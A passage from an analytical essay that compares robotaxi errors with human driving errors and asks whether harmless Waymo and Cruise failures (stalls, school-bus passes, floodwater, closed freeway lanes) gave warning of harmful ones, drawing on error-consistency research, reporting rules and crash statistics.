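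People also change their plans. After a second lap of a parking lot, most drivers would take any exit they could find, even a bad one, because they are tired of circling and their passenger is complaining. Planning software has neither prompt unless engineers build in a substitute.

Robotaxis also repeat the same error, and laboratory work suggests that current AI models generally do this. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested image-interpreting models on tasks such as clicking on the right item. A model called a second time repeated between 64% and 83% of its errors. In one comparison, a second call to the same model exposed 4 of 23 errors, while a call to a different model exposed 14. If driving software behaves similarly, a car gains little from reassessing a scene several times a second, and a person in a remote office is useful partly because she makes different errors.

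People also repeat their errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), volunteers who answered the same reasoning questions twice tended to make the same errors, and even justified their wrong answers. Repetition alone therefore doesn't make an error unlike a human one. On the road, however, horns, passengers and a firefighter's expression correct a human driver, and a robotaxi can use those signals only if someone has taught its software what they mean.

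### The argument that AI errs differently in kind

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones in their "weirdness", not in their frequency or severity. Human errors, they write, cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge and vary with fatigue and distraction, and people who make them often know that they lack the relevant knowledge. Someone who is bad at calculus will answer a calculus question with "I don't know". A language model is about as likely to make a calculus mistake as to claim that cabbages eat goats, and it is equally confident in both cases.

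The description of machine errors as scattered and made without signs of doubt is mainly about language models, and it fits robotaxis only in part. Robotaxi errors cluster around construction sites, emergency scenes and other robotaxis. The software also often signals doubt by slowing, stopping or sending a question to staff. In both respects, a robotaxi resembles a nervous human driver more than it resembles a chatbot. The Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes at speed fit the description much better, since they showed no sign of doubt.

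The argument is strongest on safeguards, which Schneier and Sanders point out are built around the errors people make. Casinos rotate their dealers because tired dealers make mistakes, and hospital staff mark the limb that the surgeon will operate on. Traffic safeguards such as flares, flaggers and fines likewise assume a driver who knows what a person holding a flare wants. Even a rare, mild error can defeat safeguards that everyone relies on, as when the officer in the Sunset District lit a flare in front of a Waymo and the car kept creeping forward.

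Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question repeatedly, in slightly different words, and combining the answers. *From Seeing to Reporting* found that errors persist, which makes this look less promising than asking a different model, although rewording the question might help more than repeating it exactly.

Missy Cummings, an engineer who became NHTSA's senior safety adviser in late 2021, argues in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, July 2023) that automation has moved human error in crashes from the end of the chain of events to the beginning, when people write the code, rather than removing it. She adds that these errors are harder to fix because they stay hidden until something sets them off.

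On this account, the honking was a human mistake, because somebody at Waymo wrote a sensible rule without anticipating a lot full of Waymos. Cummings's example from March 2023 is more troubling. A Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected lidar data that gave the right position. An engineer can easily make an assumption like that, but an alert driver who could see the back of the bus would not hit it by relying on the usual length of a bus. Whether the error seems human or alien therefore depends on whether a writer means the engineer's assumption or the car's behavior on the road.

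Some of her other examples are more like human errors. In June 2022 a Cruise car began a left turn and then stopped in the middle of the intersection, because its software wrongly predicted that an oncoming Prius would turn. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured. Learner drivers make a similar mistake when they lose their nerve partway through a turn and stop.

Cummings draws lessons for AI in general, writing that self-driving cars and language models rest on the same principles because both make statistical guesses from past examples. That is true of the parts of a robotaxi that classify objects and predict movement, but a robotaxi also has a map, laser measurements of distance and explicit rules about where it may drive. Her point that failure modes are hard to predict applies better to both. Phantom braking, in which a car brakes hard for no visible reason, surprised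 the industry, and by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about it in two Tesla models.

### Caution, or the eye of the onlooker

Many of these cases look less odd when seen as design choices. Cummings, a critic of the industry, calls it "an important safety feature" that self-driving cars stop when they can't resolve their uncertainty. Her article shows a Waymo that held up traffic on a San Francisco street in February 2023 because a back door was not completely closed. Any responsible driver would also refuse to drive off with a door open, but could reach back and shut it, which the car can't do. The cone is a similar case, and neither is a strange error of judgment.

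Caution can't explain why a car drives into something, as happened with the concrete and the towed pickup. Caution is also hard to distinguish from inability. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly fed the same still frame to a driving model called VaVAM. The model's planned paths never hit the obstacle, but only because they were too short to reach it. If a company judges its cars by collisions alone, a car that hardly moves will score well.

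Part of the oddity may also come from the person watching. "The Halting Problem", by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, analyzes 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos to study how other road users react to self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023). Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Self driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions* quotes Brown as saying that such interactions may be hard to program because "we take the social element for granted". For example, a self-driving car might stop for a family waiting at the curb, stand there for several seconds and start moving again just as they begin to cross.

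When a human driver stops for someone at the curb and waits, it means "go ahead". The car in this example may have stopped only because its software could not predict what the family would do, and set off when its prediction changed. If so, the family mistook the stop for an offer to let them go first. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) describes how drivers combine small movements to make and accept offers, show urgency and make requests. On this view, much of what looks bizarre about a robotaxi comes from people reading messages into movements that contain none.

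Brown rightly does not blame the onlookers. Other road users will keep treating a stop as a message whatever the engineers intend, so a car that ignores this is driving badly, much like one that signals left and turns right. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he still said that computers struggle with this kind of social interaction.

People upload the clips they find interesting, so his 70 videos can show how a misunderstanding unfolds but not how often it happens. Pedestrians and human drivers also misread each other, but people rarely post videos of it.

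### Do people and machines fail on the same items?

The debate so far depends on which examples each side picks. Vision researchers can test the claim with numbers by giving people and machines the same pictures and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) calls this measure error consistency.

Suppose two observers each classify 100 pictures and get 90 right. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on about 81 pictures and both wrong on about 1, so they would agree on 82 by chance. Error consistency uses a statistic called kappa, which compares the agreement that researchers observe with the agreement that they would expect by chance:

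κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the observers get the same ten pictures wrong, kappa is 1. If they share five of their ten errors, they agree on 90 of the 100 pictures, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.44. If they share only one, kappa is 0.

Geirhos and colleagues used pictures that people had viewed for a fifth of a second and sorted into 16 categories, such as "car" or "dog". They measured how much two observers' errors overlapped beyond chance, using a statistic called kappa. For pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people, 0.068 between a person and the standard image-recognition network ResNet-50, and 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network modeled on the primate visual system. If each observer were right nine times out of ten, this would mean that two people share about four errors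 in ten, a person and ResNet-50 fewer than two, and the two networks more than seven.

That result is weaker evidence for alien errors than it seemed. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) shows that kappa can't be high when one observer is much more accurate than the other, and in the 2020 study people identified 75% of the silhouettes while the networks averaged only 54%. Kappa is also noisy. Even with 400 pictures, the range of plausible values can be 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines in a well-known comparison from 2021. When Klein and colleagues recalculated that comparison with proper error margins, the gap held up, but many of the differences between networks did not.

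*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes part of the 2020 result to differences in accuracy. It used recordings from monkeys' brains and found a kappa of 0.23 between networks and 0.22 between the monkeys. So networks may not always resemble one another as closely as the 0.711 suggests.

The gap has narrowed since 2020. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 0.43 between people on a larger set of 17 experiments, and between 0.26 and 0.31 between people and three leading models. Blurring the pictures before showing them to one model raised its score from 0.28 to 0.37 and lowered its accuracy from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average. The blurring imitates what the human eye loses when it sees a picture only briefly. Some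 of the strangeness of machine errors therefore came from the machine getting a sharper picture than the people did.

Other new results are similar and still show a gap between models and people. On *LAION-C* (2025), a test that uses new kinds of distortion, values ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) sorted distorted pictures by how much harder they were for people and compared families of models at each level. Models trained on pictures and text together made the most human-like errors overall. Older networks did well on mildly distorted pictures, but on some badly distorted ones their agreement with people fell almost to chance. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

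Tests with text are harder to reconcile. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) had people and AI agents answer questions by searching collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, so the usual objection to kappa does not apply, yet kappa between people and agents was only 0.06 to 0.24. Between models of similar ability, it was about 0.4 to 0.6. When people failed and the models didn't, the people had mostly misunderstood something. The models' own failures came as often from not finding the right page as from misunderstanding.

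On reasoning puzzles, by contrast, people and models tend to fail on the same items. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 puzzles and found a correlation of 0.668 between the share of models and the share of people who solved each one. On puzzles that at least three quarters of the models failed, 48.7% of people succeeded, compared with 84.6% on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* compared 142 people with 46 language models on causal reasoning and found similar errors. But the strongest models it names scored about 0.9, compared with 0.71 for people, and resembled people less.

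These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation between averages measures whether puzzles that are hard for people in general are also hard for models in general, and averaging removes each person's individual slips. Kappa in the picture studies compares individual observers, slips included, so it will usually be lower. The same items can be hard for machines and people on average, even when a machine fails on different items from any particular person.

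### What carries over to driving

The best-supported lesson is that cars in a fleet share more of their errors than human drivers do. The difference is one of degree. If two people share four or five errors in ten, human errors are far from independent, and a confusing junction will catch out many drivers. The difference is largest where the scene is easy for people, as with the towed pickup.

A low kappa for a robotaxi would not prove that its errors were unlike a person's. Suppose a person fails on ten scenes in a hundred and the car fails on just one, which the person also fails on. Their results match on 91 scenes, but chance alone would give 89.2 matches, so kappa is only 0.17. Wolff and colleagues argue that a machine more accurate than people must rely on features that people don't use, and so behave differently from them. Lidar, for example, measures distance better than any eye but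 can miss a thin wire.

Some of the strangest failures come after classification, between detecting a hazard and acting on it. *Commit2Drive* (2026) examined ORION, a research driving model in which one part outputs detections and another answers questions in words. In a simulator, the answers contradicted the model's own hazard detections in 12.9% of scored frames, and the answer in words was wrong in 84% of the scored disagreements. A person making this kind of error would slow down for a child in the road but, if asked, deny that there was a child. In a separate test on recorded frames, the average gap between answers and detections over several such facts was 0.4% in simple scenes and 14.9% in complex ones.

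*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* found a related weakness in how driving models act. It compared their responses to scenes with and without a hazard. In the main model, Alpamayo-1.5, the hazard changed the car's behavior very little, and the car's current motion mattered more. Other models failed in similar ways, though the study could not establish a common cause. Neither study tested Waymo's or Cruise's software, but both make it more believable that a car could detect a fire hose, hesitate, and drive over it anyway, which is hard to explain as a failure to recognize the hose.

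A company could test directly whether human drivers make the same errors as its software. It could play recorded street scenes to the software and to licensed drivers, stop each clip at the same moment, and compare what each would do next. The clips would have to be hard enough for both to fail fairly often, because neither would make enough errors on ordinary streets to compare. Neither Waymo nor Cruise seems to have published such a comparison.

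## Whether harmless failures gave warning of harmful ones

A harmless failure can warn of a worse one only if someone records it. American rules required companies to report robotaxi crashes from 2021 but hardly any other failures until late 2024, so much of the early record consists of bystanders' videos and firefighters' reports.

### What companies have to report

A standing NHTSA order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems, and it counts any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property as a crash. Waymo reported 797 crashes under that definition in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

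The federal records leave out cars that endanger people without touching anything. An Arizona newspaper article, *Data* (2026), found no incidents related to freeway construction in the records for Phoenix, while Waymo's June recall lists six cars that entered closed freeway zones there in April. Both can be right, since Waymo says its cars hit nothing.

California's rules had wider gaps. In SFMTA's *Joint Post Workshop Comments* (2023), the city told the CPUC that no state regulator required companies to report unplanned stops. Some crashes also went unreported, because the CPUC did not ask for crash reports under its pilot permits and the DMV did not ask for them under its commercial ones. For the quarter ending in February 2023, Cruise reported zero pickups and drop-offs more than 18 inches from the curb, though the city thought such stops were the norm. Waymo had redacted its figure.

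On 19 September 2023, Nancy Pelosi and Kevin Mullin, two members of Congress from the Bay Area, asked NHTSA to collect more data on robotaxis. Mullin's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023) lists their requests, which included data on retrievals, blocked lanes, interference with emergency crews, and how the cars respond when traffic signals or cell networks fail. Waymo replied that it already went beyond "robust" reporting requirements, and Cruise replied that it followed existing rules. Traffic signals failed in San Francisco 27 months after the letter, and Waymo's cars stopped at intersections while they waited for answers from remote staff.

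The first rule on stalls came from the state. CPUC's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) took effect almost 18 months after the commission's staff proposed more reporting. It covers "stoppage events", in which a car stops and can't proceed without outside help. If the stop lasts two minutes or more, the company must report the time, the place and what the car blocked, including whether it stood within 7.5 feet of a railway. Stops of 30 seconds or more go into monthly totals and averages. Companies file quarterly, so the commission may not hear of a stop on 1 October until 1 February.

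The companies wanted to report only the cars their staff had to fetch, while San Francisco thought even a list of every call for remote assistance could help. The commission chose something in between. It reasoned that incidents without a collision may provide "leading indicators" before something serious happens.

In April 2026 the DMV added its own rules, which require companies to report system failures, immobilized vehicles, hard braking and miles driven, and let police send a company a notice when one of its cars breaks a traffic law (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The CPUC's requirements still apply, as the law firm Covington notes in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

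These rules would still miss some of the most instructive cases. The Cruise car on Post Street that kept a ladder truck out of position drove off once the truck had moved, so the incident would not count as a stoppage event unless someone was guiding the car remotely. A car that drives through a closed freeway lane does not stop, brake hard or register a failure, so it may not appear in any routine report unless a police officer notices it.

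The public sees less of Waymo's data than regulators do. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (2026), Luiza Hatlestad, who works on transport for a climate group in San Diego, complains that Waymo redacts how long its stoppages last and where its cars stop away from the curb. Hatlestad is an advocate, but her account matches what San Francisco said about Waymo's reports in 2023.

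Videos fill some of the gap, though they favor failures that are funny, slow and easy to film, such as a stalled car. A car that enters a closed lane at freeway speed is gone in seconds, and the people best placed to see it are busy working. The Straits Times reports that a video of a Waymo trying to get past the Highway Patrol circulated widely in early November 2026. By 17 November, the DMV had described three of that autumn's 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo's recall filing two days later seems to have been the first public account of most of the others.

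### Fire trucks and the woman under the Cruise car

A harmless failure is a useful warning only if it shares a cause with the harmful one, so that fixing the first would have made the second less likely. Two failures can happen in the same kind of place and have nothing else in common.

In August 2023, a week after the CPUC's vote, a Cruise car and a fire truck collided in San Francisco, injuring a passenger in the Cruise. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet. By then, San Francisco's firefighters had been writing reports about robotaxis for 16 months. Cruise said that its car had detected the truck but had trouble predicting its path because the truck was using the oncoming lane. This is only Cruise's account, but it fits a pattern in the firefighters' reports, in which cars handled emergency vehicles badly when those vehicles left their usual place on the road. This is probably the clearest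 case of someone warning of a harm shortly before it happened.

The crash that ended Cruise's service in California is harder to trace to an earlier odd failure. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise braked hard but ended up on top of her, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over to the side of the road, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

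The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the collision for Cruise and GM, which published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact, so the car cleared the lane as it was designed to do after one. Cruise had already described the same fault in a November 2023 recall, so the cause belongs in the best-documented grade.

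Most of the complaints about Cruise that summer were about cars that stopped and blocked the road. On 2 October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian because it moved when it should have stayed where it was. Anyone who had taken the stalls as a warning would have asked Cruise to make its cars clear the road faster, which would not have prevented the dragging and might have made it more likely.

In March 2023, two Cruise cars caught a fallen wire on their roofs on Clay Street and kept driving. This was the closest earlier parallel to the October 2023 crash in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In both cases a car pulled something along, and its software either did not detect the contact or misjudged it. Cruise never explained the Clay Street incident, so outsiders can't tell whether the same weakness caused both. The incident would still have been a good time to ask how the software could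 tell that something was caught on the car.

Cruise also delayed what others could learn from the crash. The company paid the CPUC's maximum penalty, $112,500, for failing to promptly give the agency complete information about it, Shepardson reported for Reuters.

### Stopped school buses

The school bus cases also began as an oddity. In September 2025 the Atlanta television station WXIA showed a Waymo driving around a stopped school bus. That autumn Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called it an "edge case", according to Baron.

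Waymo cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in the city's school district between May and 11 November. Austin's school district documented 19 in its letter to Waymo. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road when it drove past the bus, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Nobody was hurt. NHTSA noted that Waymo's cars were driving 2 million miles a week and thought earlier cases had probably gone unreported.

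*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation that the violations occurred because the software was designed not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While a Waymo waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of its way.

It makes sense that a driver should stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, and that a driver should not hold up a bus. But a car that waits while a school bus loads children isn't holding it up, because the bus isn't ready to leave. Fire crews had spent years asking for cars that would get out of the way. Waymo has not said that it added the feature in response, but the feature shows how fixing a harmless failure could cause a more dangerous one.

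Waymo says the fault began with software it released on 20 August 2025. If any of the Atlanta cases came before that date, the recalled software can't have caused them. Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that their performance around school buses was now "better than human drivers" (full statement in KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

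A spokesman for the Austin district said a 20th citation came after the announced fix, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* puts the number of violations after the update at five or more. The two counts may start from different dates, since Waymo released the new software on 5 November and finished installing it on 17 November.

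In November 2026 NHTSA opened a formal query, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents under review happened after the date on which Waymo said it had fixed every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and a violation leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

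The first video was a good warning of more cases like it, and Waymo treated it too lightly. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that it is not yet known whether the later cases share the cause given in the filing, and that NHTSA wants to find out. At least one does not, because in the Austin case of 12 January the car drove on after a remote employee gave it a wrong answer.

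That same month, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, but these cases were not a warning of that crash either, because it did not involve a failure to stop for a bus. Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact. Understanding AI doubts whether it should have been going 17 mph at drop-off time, about 40 feet from a zone with a 15 mph limit. A car could approach a school without enough care and still handle every school bus correctly.

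### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 floodwater in San Antonio swept away a Waymo. In May Waymo filed a recall of cars that slowed for floodwater but did not always stop. The last of those cars had received an interim remedy on the day of the accident.

The most dangerous flooding failure, in San Antonio, came before the milder ones, and no harmless failure had given public warning of it. It did give ample warning of what happened in May, when an Atlanta journalist's Waymo got stuck in water three times on one commute. In November, floodwater disabled another Waymo in San Francisco.

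These cases are probably more closely linked than those in any other sequence, because the software can do the same thing each time while the depth and speed of the water determine the outcome. A car that slows but keeps going through 4 inches of still water gets wet brakes. About a foot of fast water can carry away a small car, and two feet can carry away most vehicles. An engineer could learn a good deal about how bad this fault could get from the 4-inch case, if someone recorded it.

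### Trolley tracks in San Diego

In November 2026 a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks at the County Center/Little Italy station in San Diego as the crossing gates came down. A station guard told the local broadcaster CBS8, as reported by the Bosnian news site Mondo, that two passengers saw the gates falling and got out. The guard said the empty car then reversed through the lowered gate, breaking the gate and its own rear window, and that a Waymo employee later drove it away. Nobody was hurt.

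KPBS's *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (2026) dates the incident to Monday, which was 16 November. Asianet Newsable's *Driverless Robotaxi Smashes Through Railroad Barrier After Getting Stuck* dates it to the 17th and says, citing only "local reports", that the car had apparently made a wrong turn. The transit agency is investigating. Waymo has not disclosed the cause; it did not answer KPBS's questions about the incident and instead sent a statement about its half a million weekly trips.

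Reversing through the gate was right, because crossing gates are built to break away and safety campaigns tell trapped drivers to drive through them. The mistake was stopping on the tracks, which human drivers also do when traffic ahead stops.

San Francisco had complained since 2023 about robotaxis that blocked its trains and buses, and on the day of the power cut Waymos held up transit vehicles seven times. But a car that waits for an answer at a dark signal has a different fault from one that takes a wrong turn onto a trolley line, as happened in San Diego. Until the agency or Waymo explains the San Diego stop, we can't say that the San Francisco delays gave warning of it.

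The case also shows that whether a failure gets reported depends on what a rule counts. The car freed itself, and if it did so without remote help, the stop was not a stoppage event, no matter how close the trolley came. But the car broke the gate, and NHTSA's order covers contact with property. If it had backed out a few seconds sooner, before the gate came down, the companies' routine reports might have left the incident out.

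### Stopping in the wrong place

The best evidence that harmless failures can foreshadow injuries comes from cars that stop where they shouldn't. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reviewed Waymo's federal reports of 78 driverless crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in most of the rest, other drivers were clearly at fault. When the Waymo did make a mistake, it was nearly always being too cautious.

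In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto U.S. 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 meters past the ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles drove around it safely over the next 2 minutes and 18 seconds. A fifth, a Honda, tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the pickup complained of back pain.

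San Francisco's firefighters had been describing this error since 2022, but on roads with slower traffic. The software did what it usually does when it can't continue, and whether anyone was hurt depended on who came up the ramp. Five months later, a passenger in Miami reported that construction had forced his Waymo to the edge of its permitted area, where it braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes. Other cars had to swerve, but there was no crash.

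In Scottsdale in November 2025, a teenager got out of a Waymo that was moving at 35 mph. The car braked, ran over his foot at 4 mph, and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car. His foot wasn't broken. A human driver would have moved off it when someone shouted. Understanding AI suspects that Waymo's engineers had made the software more reluctant to move after a collision because of what happened at Cruise. That would be a sensible change in general, but it fails when the car has stopped on top of someone.

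A lawsuit suggests a similar link for curbside stops. Baron reports that a cyclist who was badly hurt in San Francisco claims a Waymo pulled over in a no-stopping zone beside a bike lane and a passenger then opened a door into her path. If she is right, the stops that the city had complained about in 2023, and that Cruise had counted as zero, were the same kind of failure without the injury.

### Injury rates

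None of this makes Waymo's cars more dangerous than human drivers. The available figures point clearly the other way.

Waymo's latest comparison with human drivers covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a difference of 841 crashes. They had 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it.

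Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) gives rates per kilometer that come to about 0.68 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 3.8 for human drivers. Waymo estimates the human rate from police-reported crashes in the areas where its cars drive, weighted to match the streets they use and corrected for injuries that people never report to the police. Clubic puts that correction at 32%. The correction favors Waymo, but without it Waymo's rate would still be about three quarters lower, whether 32% is the share of injury crashes that go unreported or the amount by which Waymo raised the count.

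Waymo's own staff made the comparison, though the company publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but the company did not open to the public there until 2025, so the sample was probably small.

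IIHS president David Harkey said that the current system for collecting data is not good enough to monitor a large expansion as it happens. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026), Justin Hughes complains that crash data on self-driving cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Infobae reports the argument that comparing a new car full of sensors with an average one, which may be old and have a distracted driver, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. That is a fair point about why Waymo's cars crash less, but it doesn't raise the number of injuries. Koopman objects that company dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down rare cases, traffic jams and minor incidents.

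Koopman is right that the benchmark is incomplete. It excludes freeways, where all the closed-lane entries happened. It also counts only crashes, so it would miss any harm to the patient whose ambulance arrived 40 minutes late on the day of the power cut. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths separately.

A fleet can still behave oddly often while rarely injuring anyone. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or nearly 4 million a week. At 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, they would have two or three injury crashes a week, most of them other people's fault if the 78 crashes that Understanding AI read are typical. If one trip in 10,000 (an invented figure) went wrong in some way worth filming, 500,000 trips a week would produce 50 such episodes, about one every three hours.

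As a robotaxi fleet grows, the counts of harmless and harmful failures both rise. The Los Angeles Times found that crashes involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company put more cars on the road, while the crash rate per mile fell. People who follow the news will notice the increase in crashes.

### Heinrich's ratio

Many people in workplace safety would say that 50 strange episodes a week are bound to lead to something worse. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. From insurance claims and company records, he estimated that of every 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor one and 1 causes a major one. Safety trainers draw this as a triangle, with the harmless accidents at the bottom, and often conclude that a company can reduce major accidents by reducing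 harmless ones.

Later writers have criticized both Heinrich's ratio and the conclusion he drew from it. Fred Manuele, an American safety consultant, pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's figures because his records have not survived. The ratio also depends on the kind of accident, since falling off a roof causes serious injury much more often than tripping on a carpet.

The share of accidents that cause injury also depends on what counts as an accident. In federal data from June 2025 to May 2026, about 10.7% of Waymo's collisions involved an injury, according to *Data*, which is close to the 9.1% (30 in 330) that Heinrich's ratio gives. But in about 43% of Waymo's collisions, the vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. If nobody was hurt in those and the federal reporting order did not cover them, the injury share would rise to about 19%, even though the same collisions had happened.

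The ratio predicts far too many injuries when applied to stalls. Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more during the power cut. The ratio would predict about 5 major injuries and 140 minor ones from that many events, and nothing like that happened. The ratio is meant for accidents, but most of these stops weren't accidents, and many were ordinary waits in traffic.

Reducing minor failures doesn't necessarily reduce serious ones when the two have different causes. Waymo could stop every car from honking at the cars around it and circling parking lots without preventing any injuries. Heinrich's idea still holds for similar failures. When a robotaxi drives into floodwater, enters a closed lane or stops on a fast road, the same error can be harmless or harmful depending on how deep the water is, where the workers are or how the next driver reacts. Each harmless case of these errors is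 therefore evidence about the harmful ones.

### Eleven entries without a collision

For the closed freeway lanes, one can work out how reassuring the lack of a collision is. Let *p* be the chance that a single entry ends in a collision. If the entries are independent, the chance that 11 in a row end without one is (1 − *p*)^11. The largest *p* that is still compatible with that record, at the usual 95% confidence, is the one that makes such a clean run happen 5% of the time:

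*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 0.24

None of the 11 entries in autumn 2026 involved a collision, which rules out a collision chance much above 24% per entry but is also consistent with a chance of zero. Adding the 13 entries from the spring, also free of collisions, lowers the limit to about 12%, though Waymo changed its software between the two groups.

The entries were also not independent, because six of the 11 came in two groups of three cars. Three cars running the same software through the same gap in the same cones are closer to one trial than to three. Counting each group once leaves seven trials and raises the limit to 35%.

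Even a small chance of a collision would matter, because the car could hit a person standing on a freeway, where its speed would make a minor injury unlikely. If one entry in 20 led to a collision, 24 entries in a row would still pass without one about 29% of the time.

The DMV acted without waiting for a collision. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, an "imminent hazard" exists when there is a substantial likelihood of severe injury unless the department restricts a company before finishing its investigation. The collision record could not have met that standard, because it contained no collisions. The DMV relied on the repeated entries and the presence of workers in the lanes, so it treated a series of harmless failures as a warning.
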